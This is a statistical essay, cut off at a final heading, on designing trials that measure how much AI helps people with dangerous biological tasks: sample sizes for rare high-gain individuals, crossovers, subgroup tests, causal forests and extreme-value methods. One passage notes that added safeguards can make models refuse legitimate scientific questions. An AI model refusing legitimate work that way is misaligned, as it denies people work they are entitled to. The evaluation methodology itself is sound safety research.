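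There is a good case for using a crossover trial with experts, because they are scarce and differ so much in experience that a few exceptional people can distort a comparison between small groups. Random assignment balances the groups on average, so an ordinary trial would also work with enough experts, but a crossover trial needs far fewer. Suppose that differences in ability have an SD of 2 points, that a person's score varies between tasks with an SD of 1 point, and that AI helps everyone equally. A crossover trial with 40 experts would estimate the average effect as precisely as an ordinary trial with 400.

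That is an argument about the average, however. For any one person, a single comparison is much less reliable, because

observed difference = individual effect + chance variation between tasks

If true gains also have an SD of 1 point, they account for only a third of the variance in observed differences when each person does one task of each kind. If gains and chance variation are normally distributed, the best estimate for someone whose observed gain is 3 points above average is a true gain about 1 point above average. The rest would typically be luck, such as a task that happened to suit them. With 10 tasks of each kind, true gains would account for 83% of the variance, and the best estimate for the same observed gain would be 2.5 points above average.

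If each person does several tasks with AI and several without, researchers can measure how much that person's scores vary under the same conditions. They can subtract this variation from the spread in observed gains to estimate how much true gains vary. With only one task of each kind, they can't tell whether gains truly differ or everyone gains the same amount and scores vary by chance.

The larger objection is that people learn. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) describes crossovers as suitable when the outcome is stable or reversible and researchers can deal with carryover, the lingering effect of an earlier treatment. Drug researchers often wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. But someone who has learned to grow cells with AI's help can't unlearn it before trying again without AI.

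Suppose each participant does one task with AI and one without. AI adds 1 point to everyone's score, and practice adds 1 point to whichever task comes second. People who use AI second appear to gain 2 points from it, and people who use it first appear to gain nothing, even though everyone gained the same amount. The average is still correct at 1 point if half of the participants work in each order. Researchers can correct for the average effect of practice, but someone who learns faster than average and used AI second would still look like a high-gain individual.

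Even the average is wrong if people learn more from one condition than from the other. If AI is a good teacher, people who start with it will carry more knowledge into the task they do without it, which makes the measured effect too small. That knowledge is a kind of uplift, since an attacker who learns a skill from a chatbot doesn't need the chatbot afterwards.

For tasks that teach little, a break between sessions may be enough to keep the first session from affecting results in the second. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants annotated medical cases with and without AI, 28 days apart. The analysis found no statistically detectable carryover between sessions (p = 0.554), though with 51 people it could have missed a moderate amount. A further 17 people enrolled but missed the second session, so their work with and without AI could not be compared.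 Losing a quarter of the participants would be a serious problem in a search for rare individuals.

The order of the tasks matters too. In the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, the crossover group always had the model on the second day, and nobody revised a plan without it. The improvement between the two days therefore includes whatever people would have gained from more time and a fresh look at their plan. If another group had revised their plans without the model, the researchers could have separated that gain from the model's effect, at least on average.

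Crossovers work best with short tasks that researchers can repeat many times, such as answering troubleshooting questions or finding weaknesses in small programs. Zhang and colleagues used a crossover for their written questions, but they asked each person too few questions to rank the gains. Crossovers are least suited to long projects such as producing a virus. A crossover version of the trial by Hong and colleagues would need a second eight-week project of equal difficulty that drew on none of the skills from the first. Matching tasks is even harder when the participants are experts, because two tasks that are equally difficult for a virologist may not be for a bacteriologist.

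As a compromise, a trial could keep the two groups for the long project and also give everyone a set of short problems, randomly assigning which ones each person solves with AI. This would show who benefits most on small tasks. The same people might not gain most on a long project, where persistence probably matters much more. It would be safer to leave the short problems until the end, since solving them with AI could teach the internet-only group something useful for the main project.

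In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. That goes too far if a company has to decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold, because a description without a comparison can't show that AI made a difference. But a close reading of the records can provide evidence about individuals that group results don't. For example, AI probably mattered for any of the four completers in the AI group who got a crucial step from a model after weeks of failed attempts, but probably not for any who rarely opened a chatbot.

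## How many participants does it take to detect a rare large gain?

Suppose AI enables 1% of people to complete a dangerous task that they would certainly have failed without it, and does nothing for anyone else. Researchers might need 300 participants per group, 800, or many thousands, depending on what they want to learn about these people. Including one such person in a trial takes far fewer participants than showing that AI made the difference.

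### Including a high-gain individual

Write π for the share of high-gain individuals in the population. Each randomly recruited participant has a chance of 1 − π of not being one of them, so

chance that n people include at least one = 1 − (1 − π)^n

The AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people. Only the AI group counts, because a high-gain individual without AI performs like anyone else. The chance that it included a high-gain individual is 54% if π is 1% and 7% if π is 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the AI group would need about 300 people if π is 1% and 3,000 if π is 0.1%.

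*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests a rule of thumb for sizing the AI group: divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this gives 100 people. The stated reason is to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but the probability that an attacker gives up is not the same as the share of people who gain from AI. Even if both are 1%, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one high-gain individual.

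If that person succeeds, the researchers still can't tell whether AI was responsible. For that they need a comparison with the internet-only group.

### Detecting extra successes

Small groups can differ a lot by chance. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of the five people with AI finished the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, a gap of 40 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about one time in four.

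To plan a larger trial, researchers choose a significance level and the power they want. Hong and colleagues chose a 5% level, 90% power and a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. At this level, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. (The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from trial to trial.) For a 90% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference must be another 1.28 standard errors higher, or about 2.93 in total. Solving for the number of people gives

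people per group = 2.93² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

where p0 and p1 are the success rates without and with AI. Hong and colleagues planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula gives 72 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 75, the number in their plan. Lower success rates require much larger groups:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People per group | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
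|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 | 14 | 29 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 | 23 | 46 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 26 | 52 |

The last two columns explain the pattern. To detect a doubling, a trial needs roughly 25 successes without AI and 50 with it, however many people it takes to produce them. The trial by Hong and colleagues had nine successes in total, because its tasks were much harder than expected.

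Fewer people are enough if nobody can succeed without AI. Suppose again that AI enables 1% of people to succeed and that everyone else fails. If AI made no difference, each success would be equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance of five successes all occurring in the AI group would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four successes, it would be 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold for significance. The researchers therefore need at least five successes. To have a 90% chance of getting them, they need enough people in the AI group to expect eight successes on average. That means 800 people per group if π is 1% and 8,000 if it is 0.1%. With 77 people per group and a π of 1%, the chance of a significant result is about one in 1,000.

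This is a good reason to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Their task was too easy, and they suggest making tasks harder with time limits or incomplete supplies. But a harder task may also cause people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded with AI's help, as happened with the harder cyberattack challenges, which almost nobody completed.

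Researchers also have to guess the base rate before the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate it. But estimating a base rate of 6.6% to within 3 percentage points would require a pilot of about 260 people, more than took part in the whole trial.

### Detecting the gain in an average score

Rare gains are even harder to detect in an average score. Suppose 1% of people gain three SDs, enough to lift a typical participant into roughly the top 0.1%, and everyone else gains nothing. The average then rises by only 0.03 SDs. For a difference of d SDs between two averages, the formula becomes

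people per group = 2 × 2.93² / d²

With d = 0.03, this gives about 19,000 people per group. If only 0.1% of people gain three SDs, the average rises by 0.003 SDs and the trial needs 1.9 million people per group. If high-gain individuals are ten times rarer, a trial needs ten times as many people to include one of them, but 100 times as many to detect their effect on the average.

Counting high scores takes about a seventh as many participants as comparing averages. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of people score more than three SDs above the mean without AI. If the 1% who gain are otherwise typical, half of them will pass that mark with AI, which raises the total share to 0.63%. Detecting this difference takes roughly 2,600 people per group. The researchers have to choose the mark in advance, since they could otherwise pick whichever one gave the most striking result.

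### Ruling out rare gains

A company may instead want to show that at most a tiny share of people gain a lot. Suppose nobody in an AI group of 77 succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^77. That chance is 5% when p = 3.8%, so a true success rate of nearly 4% is still compatible with seeing no successes.

According to the rule of three, if none of n people succeeds, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because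 of a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

In an uplift trial, the upper limit on the success rate with AI also limits the share of people whom AI enables to succeed, since they are among the successes. A limit of 3.8% is not very reassuring, because it would allow for 760,000 such people among the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's model. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 300 participants with AI, none of whom succeeded, and lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000.

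The rule of three applies only when nobody succeeds. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, some people in the AI group will succeed even if AI is useless, so researchers have to show that the difference between the groups is small. If AI has no effect, they need about 10,600 people per group for a 90% chance of getting an upper limit below 1 percentage point on that difference. Even then, the limit applies only to the average effect, which equals the share of people who succeed because of AI only if AI causes nobody to fail.

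### Accepting more false alarms

A trial can get more power from the same number of participants by using a less strict significance level. This makes sense if, as OpenAI suggests, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

The right balance depends on the relative costs and on how many models are actually dangerous. Say that 20 of every 100 models tested would double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the other 80 would have no effect. With 77 people per group, power is about 40% at the 5% level and about 70% at the 20% level:

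| Significance level | Harmful models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| 20% | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 |

The looser level avoids six misses but adds 12 false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a harmful model is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. This seems likely for models that could help someone cause an epidemic. But false alarms can also do harm. A company may respond to one by adding safeguards, and Righetti points out in his post for METR that safeguards can lead models to refuse legitimate scientific questions.

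A looser significance level helps much less when gains are rare. If AI enables 1% of people to succeed and nobody succeeds without it, moving from the 5% level to the 20% level raises the power of a trial with 77 people per group from about 0.1% to only 4%. The AI group has a 46% chance of containing no high-gain individual, and changing the significance level doesn't affect that chance.

### Measuring intermediate steps

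Researchers can also measure how far participants get, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Many more people reach an early step than finish, so a difference between groups is easier to detect there. A new trial would need about 220 people per group to detect a difference like the one in cell culture (55% against 69%).

This approach assumes that progress on a step brings people closer to final success and that researchers measure the step correctly. The original analysis of the DNA task credited many people with choosing the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that they had gone on to use the wrong ones. An error like this can mislead researchers about where people fail and how AI could help.

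Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This gives researchers data from everyone on every segment and shows where people get stuck. In their pilot, nine of the ten participants passed the first day's work on their first attempt, but only four of those nine passed the second day's. But a person who gets help to start each segment hasn't shown they could complete the whole task alone.

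Measuring intermediate steps helps detect gains that many people share, but it can make rare gains harder to detect. If AI enables an extra 1% of people to complete a step that 55% complete without it, the trial needs about 42,000 people per group, compared with 800 for a task that nobody completes without AI. When success is common, the number of successes varies much more by chance, so an extra 1% is harder to distinguish from that variation.

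### Pooling tasks and trials

Pooling results across tasks gives researchers more data from the same people, which helped Zhang and colleagues find a clear average effect with only 57 participants. Pooling works best if AI has similar effects on the tasks.

However, a group of 77 has only a 54% chance of including someone from a 1% minority, whether each person does one task or 50. More tasks would help researchers recognise such a person only if the group already included one.

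Pooling ten trials with 77 people each in the AI group would give 770 people, close to the 800 needed to detect a 1% minority on a task that nobody completes without AI. Pooling assumes that the trials use comparable tasks, participants and models. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, so ten trials would take five years, and the models would change a great deal in that time.

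The base rate probably changes more slowly, so researchers could reuse results from earlier internet-only groups. If they knew for certain that 1% of people succeed without AI, they could detect a rise to 2% with about 1,200 people, all using AI, instead of 5,000 split between two groups. Righetti says the 2025 trial helped establish a baseline for novices, but five successes among 76 people are compatible with a base rate from about 2% to 15%. The base rate would change if search engines improved or the laboratory had different supplies.

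### Using prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis starts from assumptions, called the prior, that can include what researchers already know. This can make a small sample more informative, but when the event is rare, the conclusion may depend heavily on the prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from radiology. None of 167 patients who received a new contrast agent had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But an older agent was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior based on that figure, the limit falls to 0.11%. The lower limit is justified only if the old agent is a good guide to the new one, and an older AI model may be a poor guide to a newer one.

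Researchers can't avoid this problem by choosing a prior meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that the standard neutral priors disagree when there are no successes. For 77 people with no successes, a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of 3.8%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 2.5%.

They also warn against using a cautious upper limit as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The same mistake could hide uplift. If nobody in an internet-only group of 76 succeeds and 5% of the AI group do, researchers might set the base rate at its upper limit of 3.9% to be cautious.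 AI would then appear to add only about 1 percentage point, rather than the almost 5 it adds if the base rate is near zero.

Expert forecasts are another possible source of priors, but they were poor for the trial by Hong and colleagues. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about that trial for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median virologist expected 30% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters did better, with medians of 8% and 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

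After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. If the internet-only group again achieved 6.6%, the trial would need about 68,000 people per group to detect the difference. That forecast may be too low, given how much the models' advice has improved.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial would need only about 50 people per group to detect that difference in success rates. Current trials are therefore large enough to detect a broad gain that would raise forecasts this much, but far too small to detect a gain confined to one person in 100.

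### Running longer trials

Giving participants more time is another way to get more successes, as Hong and colleagues suggest. In Righetti's survey, the estimated chance of a STEM graduate making a virus without AI was 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve. If AI doubled the success rate at both points, a three-month trial would need about 3,200 people per group to detect the effect, and a twelve-month trial about 320. The longer trial would also take less participant time overall, about 3,800 person-months per group instead of 9,500.

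This assumes that AI multiplies the success rate by the same factor however long people work. If AI instead added 1 percentage point at both times, the longer trial would need more people (about 12,000 per group instead of 2,200), because more people would succeed without AI. The effect could also shrink over time if AI mainly helps people work faster and the internet-only group eventually catches up. Participants may also drop out. In the eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 people left early or missed too many sessions.

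Long trials are also hard to fit around the release of new models. According to Righetti, companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He therefore wants separate, regular trials to check whether faster tests are reliable. If a trial found a problem after release, a company could tighten safeguards, provided the risk in the meantime was tolerable. It could not do this for a model that people had already downloaded.

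### Cost and exposure to dangerous knowledge

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would cost about $9 million, a doubling from 1% about $62 million, and a doubling from 0.1% almost $650 million.

These figures are probably too high, because a larger trial would not have to pay again for designing the tasks or writing the software. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, but he is talking about adding another AI model for people who have already been recruited. Additional people would still need pay, supplies and laboratory space. If 5,000 people attended every session of an eight-week trial like this one, they would spend 780,000 hours in the laboratory.

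Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial needed the full attention of a team of four for more than a year, but its cost was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, two of which he estimates cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. AI companies could share the cost of larger trials, but the trials would still need skilled staff to run them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers whose resources limit them to a small trial should state clearly what it does and does not have enough power to show.

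Safety can also limit the sample size. OpenAI kept its planning trial to 100 people partly because every participant would learn more about creating biological threats. It wanted to be able to repeat the trial and expected other companies to run their own, so the number of people with this knowledge would keep growing. It also checked participants' criminal records and had them sign confidentiality agreements.

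Searching for rare high-gain individuals makes this problem worse. If one person in 1,000 gained enough from AI to succeed at a dangerous task, an AI group of 8,000 would include about eight such people, who would learn from the trial what they could do. Harmless stand-ins, like those Hong and colleagues used, reduce the danger, but many of the skills participants learn would also help them work with a real pathogen.

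## Can subgroup analysis find the people who gain most?

If one person in 100 is high-gain, finding one by recruiting at random takes hundreds or thousands of participants. The search would be much easier if researchers knew what kind of person gains most from AI. They can try to find out with subgroup analysis, which compares AI's average effect in different kinds of participant, such as people with and without chatbot experience.

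A trait can predict who succeeds without predicting who gains. Suppose AI raises the success rate in a trial from 55% to 65%, and researchers split the participants in half twice, by two different traits:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning score | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Low reasoning score | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Has used AI a lot | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
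| Has rarely used AI | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

Good reasoners succeed more often than poor reasoners, but AI helps both equally. AI raises success only among experienced AI users, who do no better than inexperienced users without it. Researchers who looked only at the AI group would wrongly pick reasoning ability as the trait that best predicts gain, because success rates in that group differ by 30 points between good and poor reasoners and by only 20 points between experienced and inexperienced users.

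An interaction test avoids this mistake by comparing the gains themselves. The interaction is the gain in one subgroup minus the gain in the other, here 0 points for reasoning and 20 for AI experience. The test asks whether chance could easily produce a difference that large. For a trait measured on a scale, researchers can fit the model

log-odds of success = a + b × AI + c × trait + d × (AI × trait)

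where AI is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient c describes how well the trait predicts success without AI, and d describes how AI's effect changes with the trait. If d isn't zero, statisticians say that the trait moderates the effect.

### The tests on cell culture

Hong and colleagues ran such tests in their laboratory trial, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They had planned the tests of these three traits before learning who was in which group:

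| Trait | Factor by which AI's odds ratio changes per SD of the trait | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

None of the three traits significantly moderated the effect. Reasoning predicted success, with each additional SD multiplying a person's odds by 1.91, but there was no sign that good reasoners gained more from AI.

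The odds ratios linking reasoning to success were almost the same in the internet-only and AI groups, and the interaction test, which compares the two effects directly, found nearly no difference. Reasoning significantly predicted success in the internet-only group (p = 0.020) but not in the AI group (p = 0.075), but this doesn't show that AI makes reasoning matter less. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that people very often make this mistake of inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't.

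The estimate for AI experience is the most interesting because it suggests that AI helped less experienced users more, the opposite of what one might expect. Across all participants, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. Taken at face value, a factor of 0.57 per SD means that AI did nothing for people one SD above average in experience and tripled the odds for people one SD below. But the interval also includes no moderation, and even a slightly larger effect for experienced users.

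These tests are weak evidence that no high-gain subgroup exists, because they could reliably detect only large differences between people. Judging by the width of the intervals, they had 80% power only if a trait changed AI's odds ratio by a factor of about 3 per SD. AI's odds ratio would then be about nine times as large for someone one SD above average as for someone one SD below.

The test of biology experience also could not show much, because it compared novices with slightly more experienced novices. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale.

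Timing was also a problem. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the original 153 completed it. The researchers did not collect baseline surveys until the fifth session, so a frustrating first week with a chatbot could have affected how people described themselves.

### Why heavy AI users are not a valid subgroup

Looking for large gains among the people who used AI most can be misleading, because they chose how much to use it after the trial had assigned them to the AI group, and the traits behind that choice may affect success directly.

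Suppose AI has no effect on success, and half of all participants are persistent and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 40% of the time. If the persistent people in the AI group use AI heavily and the others use it lightly, heavy users will succeed 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the internet-only group as a whole. AI will appear to add 20 percentage points for heavy users and subtract 20 for light users. The bias can also go the other way. People who are stuck may ask a chatbot more questions, which could make a helpful AI look harmful to its heaviest users.

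A fair comparison would set heavy AI users against people in the internet-only group who would have used AI heavily if they'd had it, but nobody knows who those people are. Hong and colleagues could therefore only look within the AI group, where the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 per SD (interval 0.71 to 2.73).

They did test for an interaction with the number of YouTube searches (p = 0.38), which they could count in both groups. That doesn't solve the problem, because access to AI can change how much people search. The AI group made fewer internet searches overall, so someone who searched YouTube 100 times despite having a chatbot may be quite different from someone who did so without one.

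A valid subgroup must be defined by a trait that the assignment can't have affected, which usually means measuring the trait beforehand. In this trial, a short test at the end of the introductory lesson on LLMs would have given each person in both groups a score for skill with AI. Researchers who want to know the effect of heavy use itself could randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

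### The sample-size penalty

Interactions are hard to detect because they are differences between differences. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose that N people take part, half of them with AI, and that scores have an SD of σ (sigma) within each group. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people. If two equal subgroups make up the sample, the interaction compares four groups of N/4, which doubles the standard error:

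standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the participants for the same power. If it is half as large, it needs 16 times as many, because the standard error has to halve again. Gelman gives these examples in a 2023 post on the same subject:

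| Gain in one subgroup | Gain in the other | Average effect | Interaction | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

A trial would need 440 people to detect an average effect like the one in cell culture, but roughly 1,800 to detect an interaction of the same size and 7,000 to detect an interaction half that size. The difference between experts' and students' gains in OpenAI's planning trial was also an interaction, and that trial had only 100 people.

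If a small trial finds a significant interaction, the estimate is probably too large. A trial with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. Interaction estimates that reach significance in such a trial are, on average, more than three times the true value.

Gelman acknowledges that the factor of 16 depends on an assumption. He has in mind treatments that help everyone, but some people somewhat more than others. The worry about misuse is that AI might help a few people enormously and the rest hardly at all, which is closer to the last row of the table.

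Subgroup analysis may even need fewer participants than a test of the average effect if researchers can identify those few people, but it is difficult to know which trait to look for. Suppose again that 1% of people gain three SDs and everyone else gains nothing. A trial needs about 38,000 people to detect the effect on the average score. If a trait measured in advance picks out exactly that 1%, an interaction test needs only about 400. Only about four of the 400 would have the trait, though, and chance might put all four in the same group, so researchers would do well to recruit more people who have it.

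### Searching through star signs

Researchers who don't know which trait matters may try many, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

The standard warning about subgroup analysis comes from the ISIS-2 trial, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988). Among its 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel causes over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to increase the odds of death by 9% for those born under Gemini or Libra, while reducing them by 28% for everyone else.

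An interaction test on those two figures gives a p-value below 0.01, even though nobody thinks aspirin works differently for Libras. There are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of 12, so a p-value that small is much less surprising than it looks. An interaction test can guard against confusing success with gain, but an ordinary p-value doesn't account for researchers choosing the subgroup after seeing the results.

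An earlier trial in the same series is a closer parallel to the search for high-gain people. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by the breast cancer trials group EBCTCG, reports that the heart drug atenolol appeared to cut deaths on the first two days by 71% among patients born under Leo, compared with an average of 24% for the other signs. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, the benefit was significant only for Scorpios. A real high-gain subgroup should not depend so heavily on the period over which outcomes are counted.

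The ISIS-2 researchers doubted that even a trial of their size could reliably show which patients benefited most. They recommended giving more weight to the overall result than to the result in any one subgroup. This is good advice for aspirin, which probably works in much the same way for most patients. In a misuse trial, the same advice could hide a danger, because the concern is that a few people respond very differently. A safer course would be to treat a striking subgroup result as a hypothesis and test it in a new trial that recruits enough people from that subgroup.

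### Causal forests

Testing one trait at a time can also miss gains that require a combination of traits. Suppose three unrelated traits each occur in 20% of people, and AI adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success only for the 0.8% who have all three. Among people with any one trait, only 4% also have the other two, so that group's average gain is 2 points. Three separate interaction tests would almost certainly not detect a difference that small.

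A causal forest is a machine-learning method that can search for such combinations. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, built it from the "causal trees" introduced in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015). To build a tree, the algorithm splits participants by a trait, such as more or less than a year's experience with AI, and then splits the resulting groups again by the same trait or another. It chooses splits that make the estimated effects of AI differ as much as possible between groups. In each final group, called a leaf, the estimated effect is the mean result with AI minus the mean result without it. The forest averages the estimates from many trees, each built from a random subsample of participants.

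On its own, this procedure would tend to find spurious subgroups. An algorithm that looks for large differences will pick out groups in which the AI users happened to do well and report their luck as an effect. The remedy is honest sample splitting. For each tree, the algorithm randomly divides the subsample in two, uses the results of one half to choose the splits, and uses the results of the other half to estimate the effects in the leaves. If a split reflects only luck in the first half, the second half is unlikely to show the same difference. A person's results can help choose the splits in one tree and estimate the effects in another, so the forest as a whole still uses everyone's data.

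About 150 people are too few for a causal forest to reliably find those who gain most. If each tree used half of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial, honest splitting would use half of those to choose the splits and leave about 38 people to estimate the effects. Two rounds of splits would divide these 38 into four leaves of nine or ten people, about five with AI and five without. For a task at which half of people succeed, the standard error of the effect in each leaf would be about 32 percentage points. Averaging thousands of trees makes the estimates more stable, but all the trees use data from the same 153 people.

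Wager and Athey say that most datasets have historically been too small to do more than compare a few subgroups. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) leaves honest splitting out of its main simulations partly because it requires large samples. The simulations in *Finite-sample bias-variance tradeoff with variables related to trial participation* (2025) suggest that adding more traits doesn't necessarily help, because it can increase the noise in a forest's estimates more than it reduces their bias.

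The output can also look more precise than it is. A causal forest gives every participant an estimated effect, and researchers often plot these estimates to show how much gains vary. Rehill (2024), in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, found such histograms in 33 of 133 published papers. He warns that they can't separate real variation from noise around an effect that is the same for everyone. Researchers also can't check the estimates against the true effects, because nobody's individual effect is known. In a trial with thousands of participants, they could at least test whether the predictions are useful by using one part of the data to predict who gains most, then measuring the average effect among similar people in the rest.

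### Ratios and differences

Whether a subgroup gains more can depend on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of both novices and experts:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 point | 2.02 |
| Experts | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 2.67 |

The ratios show no interaction, but the differences show a very large one. If AI instead tripled the novices' rate from 1% to 3%, novices would gain more by the ratio, but experts would still gain ten times as much in percentage points. One headline could then say that AI helps novices most and another that it helps experts most, and both could be true of the same trial.

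Risk depends on the difference, which gives the number of extra successes. A ratio can help predict AI's effect in a population with a different base rate, but only if the ratio stays the same there.

The interaction tests on cell culture used odds ratios, so even if they correctly found no interaction, some people could have gained more percentage points than others. On a hard task, where everyone's chance of success is low, multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor adds the most percentage points for the people who were already most likely to succeed. Traits that predict success, such as reasoning ability, can therefore also predict who gains the most percentage points.

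### Traits that nobody measured

A larger trial with a better algorithm would still estimate only averages. A causal forest estimates the average effect among people with the same measured traits, and a person's own effect can differ from that average for reasons missing from the data. A subgroup's average can therefore hide a few very large gains, just as a whole trial's average can.

The traits missing from a subgroup analysis may be the important ones. Researchers can easily record someone's degree or experience with chatbots, but it is harder to measure in advance whether that person will keep going after weeks of failure or notice when a model gives bad advice. Hong and colleagues asked participants about perfectionism and confidence in their own abilities, but their published subgroup tests don't include either. Two people with the same education, experience and reasoning score might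 gain very different amounts because only one notices that the model has recommended the wrong DNA. A causal forest based on those three traits would give them both the same estimate.

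## Can extreme-value statistics estimate the largest gains?

Subgroup analysis compares averages, so it can miss a huge gain that no measured trait predicts. Another approach uses the highest scores in a trial to estimate how high scores would go among far more people. Engineers similarly use a few decades of river records to design a dam for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. Their methods come from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions.

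An uplift trial would need to extrapolate, because the best score in a small group can be far below the best in a large population. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 77 people will score about 2.4 SDs above the mean on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If researchers knew that scores were normal, they could estimate the best score in a million from the mean and SD of the 77. But a sample of 77 provides very little information about the distribution beyond 2.4 SDs. Researchers can use extreme-value theory to try to estimate the tail without assuming that the whole distribution is normal.

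### Three kinds of tail

Researchers first choose a high threshold u, which marks where the tail begins. (It is usually much lower than the success threshold.) If u is high enough, the scores above it tend to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that someone who scores above u does so by more than y points. On the right, σ is now a scale, which sets how far above u people typically score, and ξ (xi) is the shape of the tail:

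| Shape | Upper tail | Average distance above u, as u rises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ below 0 | Hard ceiling at u − σ/ξ | Shrinks | Marks out of 100 |
| ξ = 0 | Exponential, e^(−y/σ) | Stays the same | Normal scores, in the limit |
| ξ above 0 | Heavy, with no ceiling | Grows | Personal wealth |

Guus Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved in the 1970s that this formula works for a very wide range of distributions. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* states the theorem with only one condition, that the highest value in a sample, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows.

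We can see why by raising the threshold. Among people who score above u + v, the probability of exceeding that new threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξ(v + y)/σ)^(−1/ξ) ÷ (1 + ξv/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ)

This is the same formula with the same ξ and a new scale, σ + ξv. If a tail settles into a fixed form as the threshold rises, raising the threshold further must leave that form unchanged, and only the generalised Pareto family has this property. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) applies the method to the ages of Japanese centenarians and calls this stability the basis for extrapolating beyond the observed records.

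### Choosing a threshold and extrapolating

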